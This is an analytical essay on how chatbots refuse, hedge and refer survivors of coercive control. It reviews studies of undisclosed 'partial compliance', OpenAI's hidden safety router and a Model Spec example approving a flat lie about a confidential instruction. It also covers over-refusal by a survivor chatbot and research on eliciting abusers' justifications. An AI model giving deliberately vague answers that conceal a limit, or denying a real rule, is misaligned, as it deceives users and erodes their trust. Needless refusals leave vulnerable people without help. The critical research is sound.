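Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States and collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies. For each question, they gave participants a motive to imagine. For a question about the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone, the harmless motive was to help a relative get back messages and photos deleted by accident, and the malicious motive was to expose someone else's private conversations.

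Each participant used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they saw replies that GPT-4o had written beforehand to two requests, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive. One request got a full answer. The other got a bare refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection or partial compliance, and each participant saw all four types once. For some participants the chatbots turned down the malicious requests, as a developer would want, and for the others they turned down the harmless ones.

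Participants rated each reply immediately, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the average rating for each way of declining differed from the average for a full answer. "Disturbance" covers feeling bothered, hurt or distressed by how the chatbot handled the request, so it is the closest of these measures to feeling invalidated.

| Way of declining | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Disturbance |
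|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 | +1.58 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 | +1.20 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 | +1.10 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 | +0.26 |

Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal on all four measures, including helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and willingness to use the chatbot again.

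A survivor asking about her own safety has a harmless motive, so the study's harmless requests are the most relevant. For these requests, adding up the study's coefficients gives 1.8 points more disturbance after a bare refusal than after a full answer, but only 0.3 points more after partial compliance. By the same arithmetic, reactions to partial compliance were almost identical for both motives, and people with malicious motives reacted slightly less negatively to bare refusals. This doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to being refused.

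The result depends heavily on how the study defined partial compliance. GPT-4o was instructed to write something that appeared cooperative but was "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without saying that it was refusing any part of the request. Zheng and colleagues call the effect an "illusion of compliance". Nobody told the participants that the chatbot had withheld anything.

Participants noticed that they were getting less. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, they rated partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer and a bare refusal 4.2 points below. But they could notice that an answer was incomplete without knowing that the system had made it so on purpose.

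The transparency ratings suggest that many participants didn't know the partial answer left something out. They rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, although the explained refusal stated what the chatbot was doing and the vague answer concealed it. Participants rated how transparent the reply *seemed*, and a reply can seem open when its omission is well hidden. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how people would feel about the same reply if they discovered the omission.

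The choice of questions probably also made partial compliance look better. Participants could end up asking about the benefits of a balanced diet or how vaccines work. Refusing such questions looks absurd, which would make the open refusals seem worse than they usually do. A general answer about vaccines may be all that a casual reader wants, but someone who needs to find a particular setting on her phone loses much more when the chatbot leaves out the details.

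Zheng and colleagues also tested how well four things predicted each rating: what participants thought the chatbot should do, how well the reply matched their expectations, how compliant it seemed, and the motive they had been given. Together these accounted for 78% of the variation in satisfaction but only 13% of the variation in disturbance. Participants' histories might explain some of the rest, but so might mood or careless answering. The researchers didn't ask about abuse, so their findings apply to a general sample of American internet users. They couldn't check that participants stayed in their assigned roles. Each exchange also ended after one reply, so nobody could ask a follow-up question and discover the omission.

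### Whether training should reward it

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that partial compliance was less common than other ways of declining. They then tested six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. Reward models score possible replies during training so that the AI model learns to produce the kind that scores well. They often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of declining, and several ranked bare refusals first when the motive was malicious.

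The researchers conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, which is true if the aim is to match users' ratings. But participants rated full answers highest even when they were imagining a malicious motive, and a blackmailer's preference for full answers is no reason to train a chatbot to help with blackmail. A low score for a deliberately vague answer might also be justified, since vagueness is usually a fault. The experiment shows that people like partial answers more than refusals, but whether developers should train chatbots to give them depends partly on how users feel when they learn that the chatbot held something back.

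### A softer refusal or a hidden rule

The case for partial answers is that they spare people a rejection. People often do this for each other. A man who doesn't want to help a colleague move house may say that the weekend is looking busy, and the colleague can drop the subject without either of them mentioning a refusal. Zheng and colleagues cite research that treats this kind of vagueness as a form of politeness. A survivor who hears "I can't help with that" as an accusation might not hear one in a vague answer. A partial answer also gives her some information, unlike a bare refusal.

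The case against undisclosed limits is that a survivor may have long practice at finding concealed rules. Anna, whose partner kept changing the rules without telling her, had to work out from his reactions what she was no longer allowed to do. A survivor like her might notice a careful omission sooner than other people, and might take it as a sign that the system is managing her. The user in Tang and colleagues' interviews who came to prefer hard refusals objected to soft ones for a similar reason, though nobody recorded whether she had experienced abuse.

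The colleague's polite excuse also works because both people understand it. The person asking knows that "the weekend is looking busy" means no and can ask someone else. A chatbot user who doesn't recognise a refusal has no reason to look elsewhere.

Both sides may be right, because a vague answer could hurt less than a refusal while the user is reading it but more once she discovers that the chatbot held something back. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues measured only the first effect. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare ratings from survivors and other people after they learn about the omission with ratings from people who received an explained refusal of the same request.

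If survivors who had learned the truth still felt less invalidated than survivors who got an explained refusal, the case for vague answers would be strong. If they felt more invalidated, and the reversal was larger than among people with no history of coercive control, hidden limits would be a particular problem for survivors. A reversal of the same size in both groups would mean that people dislike being misled whatever their history. That would be reason enough to avoid partial compliance, but it would not be evidence of an effect specific to coercive control.

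If a study measured only whether users felt invalidated, a user who never found out that the chatbot had held back would count as a good outcome. She might rate its vague advice highly, leave her location sharing on and be in more danger than if the chatbot had refused to help her.

A chatbot could also avoid the choice by giving a partial answer and saying that it is partial, so that the user gets something useful and knows what is missing. For example, it could say, "Your phone's sharing settings list the people who can see your location. I don't give instructions for hidden tracking software, but a domestic abuse service can check for it."

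Zheng and colleagues didn't test a reply quite like this. Their redirections came closest, because they openly declined and then offered related information, and people found them nearly as disturbing as explained refusals. That might mean that admitting a limit makes a reply almost as disturbing as a refusal. But the redirections offered information on a safer topic instead of part of the answer, so people may have disliked getting something they hadn't asked for. An experiment that kept the information the same and varied only the sentence admitting the limit would show how much that sentence adds to people's distress.

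### Hedging about certainty and opinions

Hedging can conceal a limit even when the chatbot answers every part of the question. Suppose a woman asks whether it's normal for her husband to keep her bank card, and the chatbot replies that every relationship is different, that some couples find such arrangements helpful and that it may depend on the circumstances. She can't tell whether the chatbot lacks information, is withholding an answer or is treating the arrangement as fine.

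Some of a chatbot's uncertainty is real, because it has heard only one side of the story and can't know what the husband would say. Hiding that uncertainty would be worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also tells models to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", partly because users may find it condescending.

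By that ranking, a hedge is useful when the answer might be wrong. It doesn't help a woman whose husband has her bank card if the chatbot hedges everything it tells her. A better reply would say that keeping a partner's card so that she has to ask for money is a recognised form of control, but that the chatbot doesn't know why her husband has the card or whether she agreed. She could then tell what is well established and what is uncertain.

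No experiment seems to have tested how survivors react to heavy hedging, but there are indirect reasons to expect that it would bother some of them. Arditte Hall and Arditte's results suggest that people who find uncertainty threatening may assume the worst when a reply is vague. One woman in Scotland found it validating when professionals could barely hide their horror, and a reply that treats abuse as a matter of perspective conveys the opposite reaction. It may even sound like a partner who answered every complaint by saying that there are two sides to everything.

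A confident reply also has risks. Someone who has lost faith in their own judgement may adopt the chatbot's, and a chatbot that declared a user's husband an abuser after two sentences would be replacing his certainty with its own. The aim is for the user to be able to check the reasoning, which she can't do if the reply is only a verdict or a string of qualifications.

Chatbots also hedge about their own opinions. A model that follows OpenAI's 2025 document might reply, when asked whether it prefers the current president or the former one, that it has no personal political beliefs and tries not to pick sides. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for its Claude models, instead lets Claude decline to share a view on contested political questions while acknowledging that it has one.

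"I have no view" and "I have a view but I'd rather not give it" are different claims. A user may find the first hard to believe if the same system has just called her essay excellent. With the second, the system at least admits that there is a limit. In an essay, Carter predicts that survivors will hear "I can't have opinions" as the speech of a silenced person. Openly withholding a view might avoid that, or it might make the silencing more obvious. Either way, a woman who asks "do you think he's controlling me?" is mostly asking about her own situation, and the chatbot can tell her how professionals define control without settling whether it has opinions.

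Developers have been trying to reduce hedging. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The notes don't explain how the company decided which caveats were unnecessary. Someone describing a violent partner may need some caveats that other users find tiresome.

### When another model takes over

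In September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had chosen one model, usually GPT-4o, noticed that some replies seemed to come from another. An individual's investigation, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, dates the discovery to 27 September and describes a hidden switch that sent messages to gpt-5-chat-safety. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would send conversations showing "acute distress" to more careful models.

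Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system", which might switch models mid-conversation when users raised "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that the system decided message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

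The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this covered much more than acute distress, and that the switch was obvious only to users who asked about it. Users could not turn the system off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. One subscriber it quotes complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

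Users made similar complaints on OpenAI's forum. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, one wrote that the screen still displayed "GPT‑4o" after the system had moved them to GPT-5, which they found "deceptive and disrespectful". They said they could accept the new model but had "the right to know who I'm talking to". Customer support told the user who started *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that this was a safety test. The user still suspected a bug that OpenAI hadn't noticed, and asked whether other subscribers were seeing the same thing.

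That last reaction is what one would expect from an undisclosed limit. The user noticed a real change, couldn't tell what had caused it, doubted the official explanation and turned to other people to check their perception. The complaints don't show how common such reactions were, because people who didn't notice or didn't mind had no reason to post. None of the users quoted here mentions a history of abuse.

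Survivors were more likely than most people to trigger the switch, because accounts of life with a controlling partner are almost always sensitive and emotional. A woman talking to a warm, chatty model could have reached the hardest part of her story and found the tone suddenly more guarded. She might have concluded that she had said too much. Some survivors have learned to watch for this kind of change in a partner's mood, because it used to come before something worse.

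OpenAI had a reasonable motive. It wanted people in distress to get replies from the models that handled distress best, and a notice saying "you have been transferred to another model" could feel like a rejection in the middle of a disclosure. Telling users the truth when they ask is also very different from denying the switch. But a user has to suspect a switch before she thinks to ask, and a survivor who has learned not to question changes in the rules may be the least likely to ask. OpenAI could have explained the system before the conversation started, or put a small label on each reply.

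On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and would now send conversations showing distress to that model. It repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users can no longer lose that model halfway through a chat. The problem remains wherever a company sends some messages to a different model without telling the user.

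### What developers' rules say about disclosure

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to answer a request or to refuse it. With GPT-5, the company introduced "safe completions". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives, and the model can't tell which. The new training focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of guessing what the user wants it for. OpenAI reports that this made the models both safer and more helpful.

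This should help people whose innocent questions look suspicious, such as a survivor who asks about phone tracking. It also makes partial answers more common, so it matters whether the model discloses that an answer is partial. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* tells the model to "briefly explain why it cannot provide a full answer" and then give as much safe help as it can. If the user has stated an illegal purpose, the model should simply refuse. A safe completion that follows these instructions isn't partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' sense, because the user learns that the answer has a gap. The favourable ratings in their experiment therefore aren't evidence that people like safe completions.

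The same document isn't entirely consistent about this. In one of its model conversations, a user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product instead, without saying that it is declining the original request. OpenAI reasonably wants the assistant not to assume bad intentions, but this reply gives the user no sign that there is a limit.

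The document also makes an exception that allows some outright lies. Its general ranking, from most to least preferred, is a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a direct lie, and revealing confidential information. In one example, a confidential instruction forbids the model to use the word "delve". When a user who suspects this asks whether the model has seen such an instruction recently, the approved reply is "NO". In another, a user tries to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, and the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such use.

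OpenAI expects these cases to be extremely rare and to mostly involve people trying to trick the system. Lying to someone who wants to build a chemical weapon is easy to defend, but the "delve" example is harder because the user has noticed a real rule and the system denies it exists. For someone whose partner did the same thing for years, that denial would be much closer to gaslighting than a vague answer would. The exception covers hazardous information and instructions explicitly marked as confidential, so an ordinary question about phone settings shouldn't trigger it.

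OpenAI has since changed these rules. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and on 29 October it published a new version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The update also retires much of the detailed style guidance, which had included the 2025 instruction to explain a partial answer.

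The exact wording from 2025 may therefore no longer apply. The approach probably hasn't reversed, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". But a general value leaves more to the model's judgement than a specific instruction. For example, a model can give a user only true information about her phone without disclosing that it left out the part she needed.

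Anthropic's January 2026 document says Claude should be open about declining a request, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons. Claude shouldn't hand over a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best, which the document treats as a form of dishonesty, and it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but by default Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere.

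Anthropic's rules would prohibit partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues defined it, which their participants preferred to every other way of declining, but would allow a bare refusal, which participants liked least. The rules ensure that users know a limit exists, and a person used to concealed rules would need to know this to stop searching for one. But Anthropic's rules don't guarantee an explanation, so a survivor could learn that Claude won't answer and still wonder what she did wrong.

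Both companies' documents describe how their models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully match the *Model Spec*. A user can't confirm from a single conversation that a model is following its rules, because a well-disguised partial answer looks the same as an honest but short one. Researchers can check by asking a model the same question many times in different ways and comparing what it leaves out with the omissions disclosed in its answers.

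## Redirection to hotlines and professionals

Chatbots that decline a request often suggest someone else who could help. For a survivor of coercive control, that suggestion can be the most useful part of the reply, because a domestic abuse service can help her find somewhere to live or prepare for court. It can also be useless if she has already called the police and they didn't believe her, or dangerous if her partner goes through her phone. The chatbot usually doesn't have this information when it gives her a hotline number.

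### Why survivors avoid services

The thirteen women Caltekin interviewed in County Durham had all dealt with the justice system, and many of them took their cases no further than the first contact with police, often because they expected nobody to believe them. Jennifer thought the police had dropped her investigation because it was her word against his, and Sophie decided against legal action because she expected the same. When Olivia reported that someone had touched her without her consent, an officer told her the police had to pursue the case whether she wanted it or not. The officer also asked her, "just touching your breasts, how can that be sexual assault?" She stopped cooperating and complained, and the police took the officer off her case.

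Some women had better experiences. Officers told Anna at the start that they believed her, and Emily felt lucky throughout, though she compared the system to a lottery. But Anna's case dragged on with few updates, and she came to see the investigation as a continuation of the relationship because she had no control in either. "It is all out of my hands", she said. A chatbot that tells a survivor to call the police may be sending her back into a situation she can't control.

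Abusers can also use public bodies against their victims. Bella gave the council her new address on a council tax form. The council sent a copy to her former partner, who came to her door with a knife. When she reported him for stalking, the police asked her to go outside and photograph him. He also brought four civil claims against her. Caltekin cites the legal scholar Heather Douglas's interviews with 65 women, which describe abusers using the courts to continue and even extend their control.

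These interviews can't show how common such failures are, because Caltekin spoke to a small number of women in one county and excluded anyone facing high-risk abuse at the time. But a survivor who has been through something similar has good reason to be wary of a referral, and a more encouraging message wouldn't remove that reason.

In parts of the United States, doctors, therapists and some other professionals must report abuse to the police or child protective services, even if the survivor doesn't want them to. For *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,462 survivors through the National Domestic Violence Hotline. These laws had made more than a third of them less likely to seek help. *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* adds that about 8% of those surveyed, or roughly 200 people,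 had been the subject of a report. Of these, 51.2% thought the report had made their situation much worse and 11.9% a little worse.

A smaller study in Kentucky found the opposite. Of 24 people interviewed about mandatory reports, 75% thought they were better off afterwards and only one thought she was worse off. The samples may explain part of the difference, since people who contact a hotline after a report are probably more likely to still be in trouble. But people can also avoid help because of what they expect a report to do. In another Kentucky study of 388 people recruited from shelters, 63.6% said that knowing about the reporting law would have made them less likely to go to a doctor or nurse, and 59.7% said the same about a therapist or counsellor.

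The National LGBTQ Domestic Violence Capacity Building Learning Center's *There's No One I Can Trust* quotes people who had stopped asking for help. One wrote, "I stopped going to my doctor's office", and another wrote, "I now just keep everything to myself". The Learning Center and the same hotline surveyed more than 3,600 people in 2015. The data probably overlap with Lippy and colleagues' data, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence.

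Young people face stricter reporting rules because child abuse laws cover them. Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *It Would’ve Been So Beautiful*, interviewed 21 people who had been sexually assaulted as adolescents. Mandatory reporting had deterred 16 of them from seeking formal help. A teenager who fears being reported might confide in a chatbot because it isn't a teacher or a nurse. If the chatbot replied only "talk to a trusted adult," it would send them to the people they are avoiding.

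Parents may fear losing their children. The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *Survivors of Domestic Violence Report Feeling Less Safe After Contacting Law Enforcement* describes a survey of people who used its chat line and website in the spring of 2021, and mentions survivors being arrested and losing custody of their children. The sample again leaves out people who called the police and needed no further help. In County Durham, an officer begged a woman named Jenny not to stop her former partner from seeing his son, because the officer had a little boy too. Caltekin also cites research in which family courts labelled mothers who raised abuse "unfriendly" or "alienating".

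A survivor whose right to stay in the country depends on her partner has another reason to be afraid, because he can threaten to have her deported. The threat is sometimes real. In 2020, police watchdogs in England and Wales found that forces were passing domestic abuse victims' details to immigration enforcement, and recommended that they stop doing so when the only concern was a victim's immigration status. Prama and colleagues note that, for men, expectations about masculinity add to the stigma and shame that keep survivors of either sex from asking for help.

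Her partner may also find out about the call. A hotline number can appear in her phone's history or on a bill he pays, and spyware may show him what she types. Bella's former partner sent her emails showing he knew the details of her medical appointments. The Washington State Coalition Against Domestic Violence warns visitors to its website that someone can track their internet activity, and gives a phone number for people who think their device is being monitored. A survivor using a chatbot on a monitored phone needs the same kind of warning before she follows a referral, and preferably before she describes the abuse.

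### What specialist advocates can do

Domestic abuse advocates work for the survivor rather than for a court or the police. They help with safety planning and with practical matters such as housing, money and legal protection. All thirteen of Caltekin's interviewees described women's organisations as central to their recovery. Anna said that however bad she felt when she arrived, "you always feel better when you are going out". Angela found that other women had been through the same thing, and Rachel learned from a ten-week course how many forms domestic abuse can take.

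These organisations had introduced the women to Caltekin, and the interviews took place on their premises, so the sample probably missed women who had been turned away or who had tried a group once and hated it. But the interviews show that someone who has lost faith in the police can still value a different kind of service, so a survivor's bad experience with one institution isn't a reason for a chatbot to stop making referrals altogether.

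Randomised trials provide better evidence that advocacy works. In the 1990s, the psychologists Cris Sullivan and Deborah Bybee followed 278 women leaving a shelter in the American Midwest. They randomly assigned some of them an advocate, who spent several hours a week with them for ten weeks and helped them get what they needed. About one in four of the women with an advocate experienced no further violence over the next two years, compared with about one in ten of the others.

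Prama and colleagues call access to advocacy a key protective factor, citing a review led by Carol Rivas. An earlier version of that review, published by Cochrane in 2015, covered 13 trials with 2,141 women. It concluded that intensive advocacy may reduce physical abuse one to two years later for women who have been in shelters, but found no clear evidence that it reduces emotional abuse or improves mental health. This matters because coercive control often involves little violence. A survivor may get a great deal of practical help from an advocate while the emotional abuse continues.

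In Sullivan and Bybee's trial, advocates came to the women. A woman who gets a phone number from a chatbot still has to find a safe moment to call, get through, and explain herself again to a stranger. So the trial is good evidence that advocates help, but it doesn't show that giving out a number has the same effect. It also shows what a survivor could lose if the chatbot never mentions that advocates exist.

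Some survivors already have this help. *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts*, a Princeton thesis from 2026, includes an interview with a social worker in New Jersey, who said that survivors mostly use chatbots in addition to counsellors and lawyers. This is the impression of one person, who would mainly meet survivors who had found a service. But a reply that tells a woman to contact an advocate would be no use if she already has one and wants help wording an email at midnight.

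### How well chatbots answer survivors

Whether a referral is better than an answer depends partly on how good the answer would have been. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) evaluates chatbot answers to questions about partners who use phones, other devices and accounts to monitor or harass someone. The questions came from earlier research, Reddit and Quora. They were put to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for people in abusive relationships, Ruth and Aimee.

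The experts judged 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and found a fault in 86% of them. This standard was strict, because an answer failed if it left out one important fact or warning. Even so, the share of answers that were unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Most often, these answers didn't warn the survivor that she should avoid alerting the abuser while she collected evidence, or that changing a setting could make him more dangerous. The systems also recommended virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, for problems they don't solve, such as spyware.

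None of the four systems refused a survivor's question. They often recommended domestic abuse organisations and legal help, though Prakash and colleagues note that these may not help much with a technical problem. Technology abuse clinics specialise in such problems, but the researchers knew of only three in the United States. A general hotline may not be able to tell a caller whether her phone has spyware on it, so if a chatbot sends her there instead of answering, she may still not find out.

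The team also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Most felt at least somewhat confident. They rated Aimee highest on confidence and lowest on difficulty, although the experts had found its answers the least safe. Survivors can therefore feel confident following a chatbot's advice that puts them in danger, and they may have no way to tell that it is unsafe.

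Participants' comments were more cautious than their ratings. They mentioned fear of how the abuser would respond 72 times. One participant thought getting her own phone plan "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it". Participants complained 71 times that an answer was overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth, which puts a standard preamble before every reply. They raised concerns about legal action or contacting the authorities 19 times. Many wanted more emotional support from the replies.

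In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues tested newer models and looked more closely at how the replies treated the user. In September 2025 they put 50 questions, based on posts from a Reddit forum about stalking, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for domestic abuse survivors. Two people with backgrounds in social work and experience of victim advocacy, and a computer scientist trained in advocacy, rated the 250 replies.

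Gemini did best on empathy, but only 38% of its replies scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly 90% of Ruth's replies and about 80% of HopeChat's scored 1 or 2. GPT-5 did best at giving users choices, with 59% of its replies scoring 4 or 5, while 74% of Ruth's scored 1 or 2. Ruth also ignored the risks of its own advice most often, in 44% of its replies. The coders didn't always agree, particularly about choice, so small differences between systems mean little.

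Obvious bias was rare, but some examples would worry a survivor. When asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude suggested that feeling watched might be a sign of a mental health condition before it addressed the user's safety. A woman whose partner tells her she is imagining things could read that reply as the same claim. The suggestion is a misjudgement, and it also redirects the conversation from her partner's behaviour to her mental health.

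HopeChat, a chatbot made for survivors, declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't mention domestic violence. This is one of the few findings about refusals by such a chatbot. Someone who doesn't yet think of her situation as domestic violence would be turned away by a service meant for her. HopeChat also appeared to give less unsafe advice than the other chatbots, but partly because it avoided specifics. A test that counted only unsafe advice would therefore reward vague answers.

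All five systems rarely gave referrals. Most replies contained no support resources, or only asked whether the user needed any. When the systems did offer something, it was often reading material from an organisation instead of a way to reach a person. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, had found that chatbots frequently recommended abuse organisations.

Much of this difference probably comes from how the two studies prompted the models. Prakash and colleagues told GPT-4o and Claude that the user was a victim of partner abuse and instructed them to act as an advocate. Tabassum and colleagues sent only a short question, which another AI model had condensed from a longer post. Anyone could ask a one-sentence question about how to find a tracker, so the models may not have inferred that the user might need more than technical help. The short questions may also have made the replies less empathetic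 than a full account would have. If this explanation is right, referrals depend heavily on whether the user says that she is being abused, and many survivors don't say so or don't know it.

Another study is relevant to what chatbots recognise as abuse, though it didn't test how they answer survivors. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave each of six systems 1,600 prompts asking it to write an abuser's justification for acts such as tracking a woman's location or threatening her online. Four systems, including Gemini 3 Flash, refused less than 1% of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

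The researchers then took 300 of the prompts and changed only the woman's relationship to the user. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was the user's wife or partner as when she was a stranger or an acquaintance, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers had chosen more of the kinds of prompt that the systems had complied with before, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Most of the prompts Claude complied with were about monitoring. All six systems refused nearly every prompt that began by mentioning the EU directive on violence against women.

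These systems could identify the abuse but often didn't when it happened within a relationship and nobody called it abuse. If the same weakness affects replies to victims, a woman who writes that her husband tracks her car might get advice about trust, while one who writes that a stranger does it might get a warning and a number to call. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to test with their method.

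### When the chatbot should have given a referral and didn't

Users who complain about referrals usually say they didn't need one. For example, one man felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reports the opposite problem, that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources.

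The article is based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they also wrote a list of what a good reply should contain, with AI help on the first drafts. A panel of three AI models then judged the replies against the lists.

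In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for getting the person help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still contained some route to another person, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The remaining 5.5% offered no such route, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis. This failure was much less common than missing a step, but it is still serious for anyone in danger.

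The more common fault was a referral that was incomplete or too general. For example, a model might name a suicide hotline but not suggest that the user contact someone nearby, which the clinicians had also wanted. The typical model almost never moralised. It included 70.3% of the recommended steps for getting help, weighted by importance, but only 46% of those for calming the situation.

The result also depends on the scoring, because the judges looked only at the last reply in each conversation. In 21% of the longer conversations they marked down, the model had offered a route to help earlier but not in its last reply. Rein and colleagues reasonably want the help to appear in the message the user is reading. But a user who has already said she is afraid to call a hotline may feel ignored if the chatbot repeats the number every time, and a benchmark that rewards repetition could encourage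 developers to train chatbots to do this.

One system returned an empty reply in 7.5% of the conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. A benchmark that counted refusals would have recorded every empty reply as safe. A survivor who became increasingly upset while describing her partner might therefore get an empty reply when she most needed an answer, and she wouldn't know why.

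*DistressBench* contains no conversations specifically about domestic abuse, and it assumes American crisis services. Its results are relevant to survivors because they sometimes feel suicidal, but the right referral may differ. Staff on a suicide line can help a survivor through an immediate crisis, but they may not know how to help her leave a man who controls the bank account. A domestic abuse hotline may suit her better, even if she mentions suicidal thoughts as well as abuse.

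### What California's law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires some referrals by companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes ordinary customer service bots and some others. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or mention harming themselves.

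The company must publish the protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must also report to the state each year how many of these notices it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law has separate rules about telling users they are talking to an AI and about protecting children.

The case for such a duty is reasonable because companies haven't reliably done this by themselves. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, lists published tests. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots fully met a standard for responding to a crisis. In another, a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

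SB 243 gives companies reasons to use the same text for every notice, although it doesn't prescribe the wording or stop a chatbot from also answering the user. Companies can easily count a standard notice for the annual report and prove in court that they displayed it. If the model writes a new referral for each user, it may get the hotline number wrong or leave it out, and every omission is a possible violation. A lawyer would probably prefer one approved sentence that appears whenever the user mentions suicide.

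A fixed notice has advantages for users too, because the number will be right and the notice can't turn into a lecture. But a word may trigger it even when the notice doesn't fit the situation. Suppose a woman writes, "He says he'll kill himself if I leave." Her partner may be using the threat to keep her from leaving, which is a common tactic in coercive control. She hasn't expressed any wish to harm herself, so the law doesn't require a notice, but a cautious filter might still give her a number for suicidal people and nothing about what her partner is doing.

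SB 243 doesn't require a referral for domestic abuse. A company that bases its referrals on the law could comply fully and still fail to name a service that could help a woman whose husband keeps her bank card.

### Three referrals for the same disclosure

Suppose an American woman tells a chatbot that her husband keeps her bank card, makes her ask for grocery money and looks through her phone at night. She asks whether this is normal. The chatbot could refer her to a hotline in several ways. The replies below are invented, but the phone number is the National Domestic Violence Hotline's.

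| Referral | Reply |
|---|---|
| A number alone | "If you are experiencing domestic abuse, call 1-800-799-7233." |
| A number after an answer | "Keeping your card so that you have to ask for food money, and searching your phone, are recognised ways of controlling a partner. I only know what you've told me, but your concern makes sense. The National Domestic Violence Hotline, 1-800-799-7233, can talk it through with you." |
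| A choice of services, with a note on privacy and calling | "If he checks this phone, he may see our chat, so use a device he can't get into if it's safe to. What you describe is a recognised way of controlling a partner. You could call the National Domestic Violence Hotline, 1-800-799-7233, without giving your name, or look for a local advocate who can help with money and housing. The call may show up on your phone or bill. You can ask either service what it would have to report before you tell it anything. You can also keep talking to me." |

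A reply that only gives a number to call "if you are experiencing domestic abuse" doesn't answer her question, which was whether she is experiencing it. She may decide that the hotline is for women with bruises and never call. Calling from her own phone could also alert her husband. The short reply would be better for someone in immediate danger, who has no time to read a paragraph before finding the number.

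The same hotline number means something different to her when the chatbot answers her question first. She learns that other people recognise what is happening to her, which also explains why the chatbot is suggesting a domestic abuse service. If she is too frightened to call, she has still learned something. The reply also makes clear that the chatbot has heard only one side. But it doesn't address the risk posed by her partner searching her phone every night.

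The last reply addresses more of the reasons survivors give for avoiding services. It puts the privacy warning first because the conversation could be dangerous if he reads it. It offers her a choice of two services, and she can keep talking without using either. For someone like Olivia, who watched an officer make a decision "above [her] head", having that choice might matter as much as the information.

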